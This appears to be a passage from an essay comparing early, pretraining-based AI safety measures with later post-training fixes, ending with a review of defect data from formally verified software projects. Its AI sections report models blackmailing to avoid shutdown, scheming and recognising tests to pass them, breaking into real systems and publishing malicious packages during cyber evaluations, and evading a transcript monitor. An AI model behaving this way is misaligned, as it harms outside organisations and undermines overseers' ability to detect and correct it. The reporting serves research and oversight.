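In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small share of the weights in every layer for the subject they wanted to remove. Text labelled as being about that subject could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

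To measure how much knowledge leaked into the rest of the network, researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew, although the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

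They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, it had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered text, but the method required about 5% more compute. An attacker had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology to restore the lost ability, the same as for a strictly filtered model. Restoring it took only 13 million tokens when biology had been removed by unlearning after pretraining.

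### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules beside the main part of each layer, one for every sensitive subject. With four subjects, the layer's output is

core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + m₃ × module₃ + m₄ × module₄,

where each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if not.

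When a batch of training text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict it together, with the other three modules off. The algorithm always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The core can therefore learn the ordinary English in a virology paper, while most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. On general text, the algorithm always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

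Deleting the virology module should leave something close to a model that was never trained on the virology papers. Roland and colleagues tested this by comparing GRAM with models trained on filtered text. On their scale, a model scores 1 if it predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 if it only matches that model halfway through its training. In a first test with children's stories, both methods scored 0.99 on stories about aliens when they kept that subject. On stories about deadlines, which both had removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. Scores for a removed subject stay well above zero because much of the skill needed to predict any story is skill in ordinary English.

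The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM produced all five from a single run and could in principle provide all 16 combinations of the four modules.

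The team also compared GRAM with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text. MaxEnt appeared to work at first, but the model regained most of the lost ability when the team trained it on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. GRAM resisted the same retraining about as well as filtering did. This was a weak attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text could restore some of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

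GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training text unlabelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects the models were not supposed to know, while filtered models scored 0.85 because they had learned those subjects from the unlabelled half.

From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. As the models grew, both methods left them further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. That is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. Someone trying to misuse a model cares about its absolute ability rather than the gap with an unfiltered model. The team also had the resources for only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

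A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. The developer pretrains a model on filtered text and then, instead of adding safety, adds each dangerous subject in a small detachable part called a LoRA adapter, which is easy to withhold. GRAM did better when several subjects were enabled at once and when labels were missing.

### Size, labels and foresight

All of these models are small, with at most 5 billion parameters, while the open Olmo 3 model has a version with 32 billion. With small models, researchers also have to remove substitutes for weapons knowledge, such as Spanish or medicine. The trend with size is favourable so far, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt.

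Inaccurate labels are a more immediate problem. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless, and it discarded over 8% of the training data. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their own labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduces the model's general ability. Absorption should help too, but the GRAM experiment tested it with a random half of the labels missing. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as missing everything written in slang, and nobody has shown that absorption works despite such mistakes.

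Filtering and routing also require the developer to know the hazard in advance. If a subject turns out to be dangerous a year after release, the developer has no module to delete and would have to pretrain again or try to fix the existing model. Some dangerous knowledge may never separate cleanly from useful knowledge, since making a vaccine and making a weapon draw on much of the same biology. A model that lacks a fact can also still use it if a search tool finds it, so Shilov and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, want other safeguards too.

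Ignorance of virology also does nothing about a model's aims. That is why Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining.

After a module is deleted, an auditor can confirm that the virology weights are gone, much as an auditor could check the list of systems that the charity's assistant could reach. Tests are still needed to find out whether the core also learned some virology.

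Roland and colleagues describe their work on GRAM as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. GRAM would complicate training, and the researchers do not yet know whether ordinary post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between its modules.

Filtering is already in commercial use. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology content out of the pretraining data for an open-weights model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Outsiders can rarely judge how well the filtering works, because companies reveal little about their pretraining. Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

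## The case for adding safety after pretraining

Many faults appear only when people use a finished model, when it is too late to filter the pretraining data. Defenders of late training point out that a developer can correct these faults in post-training without repeating months of pretraining. They also argue that ordinary pretraining helps, because a model trained on a vast amount of law, ethics and fiction already has some grasp of what blackmail is and why people condemn it. Post-training then only has to get the model to act on what it has learned.

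The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models had blackmailed people in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers looked for the cause and which remedies worked.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In one version of the test, the model works as an email assistant in an invented scenario, with the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

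Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might not have covered situations like the test. They concluded that the third was the main cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk, whereas in the test it could act by sending emails. Without clear guidance, the model reverted to its pretraining prior, the behaviour it had learned from pretraining text. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction, where many AIs behave badly.

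In an experiment that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. The model's safety training was apparently tied to the Claude character and had less effect when the model played a different one.

Critics of late training could cite this diagnosis too, since it means that pretraining still shapes a model's behavior wherever later training has a gap. But Anthropic also learned from it what to fix.

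### Training on near-copies of the test

To reduce misbehaviour, the team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical shortcut. It kept about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which the model did not take the shortcut, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Although these examples closely resembled the tests, the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

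The researchers then improved the answers by giving the model an extra instruction while it generated them, for example to be open about its uncertainty, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training so that Sonnet 4 would learn to behave this way without it. In the new answers, the model discussed why the shortcut was wrong, whereas before it had often just ignored it. Training on the new answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and expanding the set to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

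Three million tokens of a very different kind of example matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies. In these examples, the user has the ethical problem and the model only gives advice. One user, who designs cyber defences for a power grid, asks whether automatic systems should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can. Claude asks what went wrong in an earlier accident, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

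The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

### Passing the test without passing the audit

Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit, in which an AI system tests the model in many kinds of situations. Training on near-copies lowered the blackmail rate but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

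The same thing happened with a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had switched to the broader methods.

Kutasov and colleagues regard the blackmail as one symptom of a wider fault. Training on near-copies of the test treats only the symptom, and the test can then no longer be used to detect the fault. If the charity's staff had trained their assistant on the auditor's list of trick requests, the auditor would learn very little from a perfect score on that list.

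### Changing what the model expects of an AI

The researchers also tried to change the pretraining prior itself. They took a base model and trained it on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, in the form of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Then they gave it a small amount of ordinary conversation training. The stories did not target blackmail, yet a large, carefully made mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (These figures are for the blackmail test alone and for lightly trained models, so they are not comparable with the 22% above.)

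Some of the stories showed a character handling difficult conversations in a psychologically healthy way, by setting boundaries or managing self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the focus on psychological health matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations containing the same information did. The team's explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, while conversations mostly teach it how to use them. If a conversation presents a new fact as an assistant's answer, the model may instead learn that assistants make things up on that subject.

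This training is close to a method called model spec midtraining. A developer can apply it to an existing base model, and it requires little data. The largest training set had about 350 million tokens, about 0.006% of the text used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

To test whether later reinforcement learning would wipe out the effect, the team gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had learned from the documents. Those three kept their advantage, and alignment continued to improve during the training.

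However, the team chose tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of safety training does not undo another. It provides little evidence about whether safety training lasts through long training on programming or office work, where a model can sometimes earn rewards by cheating, or through training by customers, which can weaken safeguards. For the same reason, it is weak evidence against the idea that training in other skills caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

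In a simpler change, the team added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to some of its conversation-based safety tasks. The tools were of no use for the tasks, but training on this mixture reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests faster than training on plain conversations. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on these tests.

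### OpenAI's rules against covert action

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied a related fault called scheming. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) defines it as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers measured it by looking for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

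Researchers wrote a short set of rules for two existing models, o3 and o4-mini. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They also require the model to report any breach, and to refuse and alert someone when it can't comply. The researchers then trained the models to read the rules and reason about them before acting. They hoped a model that understood the principles would apply them in new situations.

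The researchers tested whether the training carried over to more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training material. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is good evidence that late training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, although rare but serious failures remained.

The training had less effect in another OpenAI test, which uses conversations representative of real use, including cases where ChatGPT might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Deception on this test fell by a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods and says it doesn't fully understand the gap between them.

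One possible reason is that the models had learned to recognise tests. To check, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. The models also became more aware of being tested after the training against covert actions. Part of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore come from better recognition of tests rather than greater honesty.

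Anthropic ran into the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model scored 0% for misalignment on some of the company's existing tests, largely because it recognised them and chose the most ethical action to pass. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test, its misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

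Engineers normally train a model until an unwanted behaviour disappears. OpenAI points out that this disappearance is ambiguous when the behaviour is concealment, because a model that has become honest produces the same test results as one that hides things better. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page summarises a July 2026 paper that found that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe will earn a reward, even as visible misbehaviour declines.

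### Faults that nobody foresaw

Some people in cybersecurity think developers cannot build in all of a system's protection from the start. The security entrepreneur Jeremiah Grossman (2026), in *AI Security will be Bolted On*, argues that designers cannot defend against attacks that nobody has invented yet. One example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Grossman says the people who built the underlying technology did not anticipate this attack, though they were not careless. Developers learn what matters from research and real break-ins, so some AI security will always be added later.

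Grossman offers this as a position and presents no data on AI. Even if the position is right, early design can still do a lot, because it can rule out a whole class of errors without predicting each attack. For example, Grossman's list of unforeseen attacks includes buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A team using SPARK can prove that its program never does this, and the proof covers overflow attacks that nobody has thought of. Ruling out errors this way is harder for a language model, because nobody has a comparable list of the errors it can make.

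If some faults are bound to appear late, the speed of repair matters, and AI may make repairs much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find post-training remedies for ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to trick prompts. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, then tried to improve on the result.

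The best methods significantly reduced the faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods. But the agents only worked on faults that somebody had already described and built a test for, so they would not have helped with a fault that nobody had noticed.

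### Safeguards outside the model

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that much of the work on making models safe is aimed at the wrong place. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, such as phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to make it refuse to write emails at all.

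Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and then add a misleading headline, so a model that never wrote anything false could still help spread disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where the harm happens. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that runs its own model can also review accounts for suspicious activity, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they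 think models should refuse to produce.

If they are right, whether safety training comes early or late matters less for misuse, because the model lacks the necessary context either way. Anthropic partly follows this logic by offering the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different filters.

However, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to choose case by case. Data filtering is a good example of a measure that works best in the model, because a model trained without virology data doesn't have to infer why a user is asking about viruses.

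AI systems have also changed since 2024. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign may build the fake login page as well as write the email, which would give it the context it needs to refuse. An attacker can get around this by splitting the job into separate requests. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for harm that no user asked for, such as an assistant blackmailing its own operator, which a mail scanner would not prevent.

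### When models attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, Claude models did serious harm that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company found a fourth incident in August. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

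Claude Mythos 5 found a document saying that an employee of a fictional company would regularly install a software package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish malicious code under the package's name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. To register, it looked for a phone number and some cryptocurrency, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into the firm's live database.

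Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and downloaded users' records.

Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment in September. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. When the researchers replayed key moments with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the connection was live.

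The researchers also tried reminding the model to stay within the exercise. It stopped in 90% of replays when reminded immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when reminded three steps earlier. Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

These incidents count against the case for late training. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both came after Opus 4.5, the first production model to benefit from the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's pre-release audits had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. A developer can only fix a fault it knows about, and here outside organisations suffered the consequences before Anthropic noticed anything.

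### Anthropic's explanation and its repairs

Anthropic replies that Mythos 5 had too little safety training of the right kind. During development, the company had early versions of tasks that teach a model when to stop. In one type, the developers make a task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the tasks "a mistake".

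An experiment supports this account. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it on a wider range of these safety tasks. They scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released model about 4.1, and the version with the wider range of tasks about 2.8. All three had the same pretraining, so the differences came from later training. These results do not show that the extra training would have prevented the attack, because the scores come from simulated scenarios judged by an AI model.

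Newer models also behave better in a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may overstate the danger, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did harm only after correctly concluding that the setting was fake. But improvement has not been steady, since the older Opus 4.6 took such actions in only 21% of runs.

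Safeguards outside the model would have helped. Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the tests, and it found that the filters sold with Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. But a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when that reasoning was included, compared with about 50% when it was removed.

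Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. This time the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration error cannot fully explain such behaviour. Other companies' models have similar faults. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

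### Does late training carry over?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, now gives priority to finding the causes of misbehaviour and catching it as it happens.

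Kutasov and colleagues would agree with part of this, since their training on near-copies generalised poorly. They claim that good explanations and varied material make late training generalise better, and the advice experiment and OpenAI's results both support this. Lindsey's criticism also doesn't show that early training would do better. The models in the pretraining experiments were far too small to carry out an attack like the one on PyPI, so nobody knows whether safety learned during pretraining would have held up in the same situation.

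The harder problem for late training is that developers may stop noticing the faults they need to repair. OpenAI's researchers relied on reading their models' reasoning, and Anthropic did much the same after the incidents. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning unwritten, reading transcripts will reveal less about why a model did something.

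Developers can rely on fixing a fault in later models only while its first occurrence does limited damage. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and Anthropic could study what had gone wrong and train later models differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

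## What correctness-by-construction projects measured

Most of the figures on correctness by construction come from Praxis, which counted defects and working days on its own commercial projects. Chapman (2005), in *Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK*, lists five of them:

| Project | Year | Lines of code | Lines per person-day | Defects per thousand lines | Defects this implies |
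| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDIS | 1992 | 197,000 | 12.8 | 0.75 | 148 |
| SHOLIS | 1997 | 27,000 | 7 | 0.22 | 6 |
| MULTOS CA | 1999 | 100,000 | 28 | 0.04 | 4 |
| SAWCS | 2001 | 39,000 | 11 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Tokeneer | 2003 | 10,000 | 38 | 0.0 | 0 |

The last column is not in the slides but follows from them. MULTOS CA has 100 thousand lines, so

0.04 × 100 = 4 defects.

Four of the five rates are therefore based on six defects or fewer, so chance can affect them a lot. If a team averages 0.2 defects per thousand lines, its 10,000-line programs would have two defects on average, but about one in seven would have none.

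The projects also used different versions of the method. CDIS shows information to air traffic controllers. The team specified it mathematically, but Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, records that the code is in C, and the project involved very little proof. MULTOS CA issues the digital certificates that protect a type of smart card from forgery. According to Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, only about 30% of it is in SPARK, and the rest is in full Ada, C++, C and a database language. The low rate for MULTOS CA is therefore evidence for the team's whole way of working, not for SPARK alone. On SAWCS, where the team used proof heavily, the tools generated 18,655 statements to prove. The automatic prover handled 94.5% of them in 2002 and 97.2% in 2005, which left 515 for people.

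The projects also defined defects differently. The CDIS figure covers defects of all kinds in the first 16 months after delivery. For MULTOS CA, Praxis counted the errors it corrected under a one-year warranty. *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004) explains that the warranty covered departures from the formal specification, which the customer had agreed to treat as the definitive statement of what the system should do. A mistake in the specification itself would not have been a warranty defect.

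The SHOLIS figure is harder to interpret because a rate of 0.22 implies about six defects, but Amey, who also worked at Praxis, wrote that nobody had reported an error in sea trials or early use. Both could be true if the six defects were found in acceptance testing, where Amey says a few problems did appear. The fall from 0.75 to zero does not show that the method steadily improved.

### Proof against testing on SHOLIS

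SHOLIS advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land in the current conditions. Praxis built it under a British military standard that required formal specification and proof, which many suppliers had called unrealistic. The program's 27,000 lines of code came with 74,000 lines of SPARK annotations.

The team recorded all 330 faults that could have reached the finished system, and how it spent its 19 person-years. King, Hammond and colleagues used these records in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* to calculate how many faults each activity found per day of effort.

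| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of total effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% |
| Testing the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% |
| Proof about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% |
| Testing individual units of code | 15.75% | 25% |

Proof about the specification found about 53 faults in roughly half a person-year. Unit testing found about 52, but took almost five person-years.

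This comparison includes the time engineers spent deciding what to prove and writing the proof annotations. It leaves out the effort of writing the formal specification, because Praxis would have written one anyway. A company that normally specifies its software in English would have to add that effort.

The order of the work also affected the results. Specification proof came first, when many faults remained. Most code proof came after a lot of unit testing, so it could find only the faults that testing had missed. King and colleagues checked a few of the faults found by unit testing and confirmed that code proof would have found them too.

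A fairer comparison comes from a period when one group was proving things about a specification while another wrote test cases from it. Both groups had already reviewed the specification. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults and the test writers found four. King and colleagues think the provers found more because proving something about a specification requires understanding exactly what it means. Some of the faults they found this way would not have made the proof fail. But finding faults at this stage was only a side benefit for the test writers, whose tests later found many more.

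King and colleagues did not analyse how serious the faults were. Code proof mostly found errors that would have occurred only in very unlikely circumstances. One was more significant, and once the developer understood it, they could put the system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons. Unit testing found faults that could have occurred in realistic use, including errors in two small but critical calculations. Proof could not have caught the calculation errors because SPARK's mathematical model did not cover rounding.

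The specification did not cover some requirements. For example, SHOLIS had to keep working while someone replaced its circuit boards, and Amey notes that the team's notation could not express this. King and colleagues expected testing to remain important for such requirements, and for timing, hardware and compilers. They describe SHOLIS as a commercial project and "not a scientific experiment". The project is good evidence that proof can find specification faults with little effort, at least for a team that already knows how to do it.

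### Tokeneer under the NSA's conditions

The US National Security Agency (NSA) paid for the Tokeneer project to find out whether a company could meet a demanding security standard at a reasonable cost. The standard was level 5 of the Common Criteria, an international scale of security assurance that runs from 1 to 7. Three Praxis engineers worked on the door station part-time and recorded 260 person-days. They used the full method only for the security-critical core.

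The NSA also tested how well the process coped with change. Partway through the design, it asked for the station to admit people without rechecking their fingerprints if their card already held a valid authorisation. Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, adds that the project had a fixed time limit. The team did not finish some activities and estimated what they would have cost.

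An American company, SPRE, built simulators of the door and fingerprint reader and tested the core independently. Its automated tests simulated a year of activity in about two weeks, including power cuts, backups and rare events such as the change from summer to winter time. SPRE found no critical or major failures. The two minor failures within the project's scope were omissions from the user manual, and a review board ruled other failures out of scope. Barnes and colleagues concluded with 90% confidence that the core's reliability was above 0.9999 in the situations tested. They warned that nobody could be sure it contained no defects, but Croxford's (2006) presentation for Praxis, *Industrial case study*, advertised "zero defect secure software".

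The productivity figure of 38 lines a day looks better than it should because it leaves out SPRE's work. Praxis spent only 4% of its effort on system testing, compared with about 25% on its other projects. The rest of the work took 249.6 days. If testing had taken the usual quarter of the total, the project would have needed

249.6 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 333 days,

or about 30 lines a day. That is still the highest rate in the table, but Tokeneer was also the smallest program.

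The conditions were controlled in that outsiders set the task and tested the result. But nobody built the same station by another method under those conditions, so we cannot tell from the project how much difference the method made.

### The faults in Tokeneer's code

The whole project became public in 2008. In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008), Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, reports finding a logic error in less than an hour, in the second file he examined.

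The station kept a record of whether anything had gone wrong with its log. Most of the code that updated this record preserved any earlier fault. But after deleting a log file, the program combined the old and new results with "and" instead of "or", so a successful deletion erased the record of an earlier fault.

Spinellis also criticised the program's style and its productivity figure. The program lists the names of 17 log files on 17 nearly identical lines, where a couple of lines could generate them all. Such repetition makes a team look more productive. It also makes defect density look lower, because simple lines make the program longer without adding many faults.

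By 2011, people had found five defects in the core. Barnes, who worked on the project, calls two of them completely harmless and the other three potential insecurities. One of the three was an overflow, which could happen because the program multiplied a time in seconds by ten before checking that it was in the allowed range. A security officer could crash the station by loading a badly formed settings file, possibly while the door was open. The team had proved that many other run-time errors could not happen, but left out overflow checks because the tools of the time handled them poorly.

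With five defects in 9,939 lines, the density is

5 ÷ 9.939 ≈ 0.5 defects per thousand lines,

or 0.3 if only the potentially serious ones count. Either figure is well above the 0.1 that Praxis advertised. But Tokeneer has also had far more scrutiny than most programs, including from analysis tools that did not exist when Praxis wrote it. The other four programs might look worse too if outsiders had spent years examining them.

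Barnes writes that newer tools, more proof and a study of test coverage (which parts of the code the tests had run) could each have caught one of the three serious faults. Accounts of the project's test coverage differ. Barnes and colleagues describe tests that covered every statement and branch, but Barnes writes in 2011 that the team would ordinarily have collected coverage figures, which implies that it did not on this project.

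Tokeneer allows one useful comparison, because the engineers who wrote its core also wrote its support software, but without SPARK or a formal design. Later reviews found the most significant errors in the support software. Barnes takes this as a fair sign that the method improved the core. The engineers' skill can't explain the result, but differences in the task might, since the support software had to deal with the simulated equipment and the core did not.

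Later testing against a separately written model of the station also found nine odd behaviours. In one, a security officer tries to load new settings from a faulty disk, and the station switches to its default settings instead. If the officer checks only the setting they meant to change, and its default matches the new value, the update appears to have worked. But the default closing time may be an hour later than the intended one, so the station would admit people after hours. Proof would not have prevented this, because the problem was in the specification.

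In *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018), AdaCore, a company that sells SPARK tools, returned to the program. Engineers reduced the number of unproved checks from 234 to 39 and justified those 39 by hand. They then planted four security flaws in the code, including a back door and an information leak, and the tools detected all four.

### The claims about the C-130J

People often cite the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, as proof that better software can also be cheaper. Lockheed wrote about 80% of the core software for the aircraft's mission computer in the SPARK programming language, working from a specification written as precise tables.

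Chapman reports that Lockheed saved 80% of its expected budget for a very expensive type of testing, which has to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The code reaching this stage reportedly had less than a tenth of the faults normal for safety-critical software. Chapman gives SPARK only part of the credit, and also mentions Lockheed's mature processes, formal requirements and automatic test generation. The team had used only the most basic SPARK analysis, without proof.

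Four years later, Amey went further, claiming that quality had improved by "one or two orders of magnitude" (10 to 100 times) and that development had cost a quarter of what was expected. An 80% cut in one testing budget is very different from a 75% cut in the cost of development, and neither account gives the number of defects, the size of the program or the original budget. Both savings are also relative to a forecast. The C-130J is reasonable evidence that basic analysis can save a lot of testing, but the broader figures are too poorly documented to compare with those in the table.

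### seL4 and CompCert

Two research projects went much further with proof than Praxis had. One produced seL4, the verified core in the HACMS vehicles. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always follow an abstract specification, which also rules out crashes and unsafe operations.

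Ordinary testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144, although none of those came from a flaw in the underlying algorithms. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 11 person-years, plus another nine for general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Without the reusable tools, and with 220 working days in a year, that is

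8,700 ÷ (13.2 × 220) ≈ 3 lines a day,

less than half the rate for SHOLIS. The team later put the cost at a little under $400 a line. Chapman, by comparison, was urging customers to demand fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines for less than $100 a line. The seL4 team considered its cost low for software at the highest levels of security, but it is well above the ordinary cost that Praxis claimed for its own method.

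The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy described in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). Leroy and colleagues proved that whatever it produces behaves as the original C program should. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Coq, roughly three quarters of them proof. The proof did not cover some steps, such as reading the source text and assembling the final program.

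CompCert was then tested independently, which most of the Praxis programs never were. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested. The bugs they found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof did not cover. After about six years of computing time, they had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code, although every other compiler they tested sometimes did.

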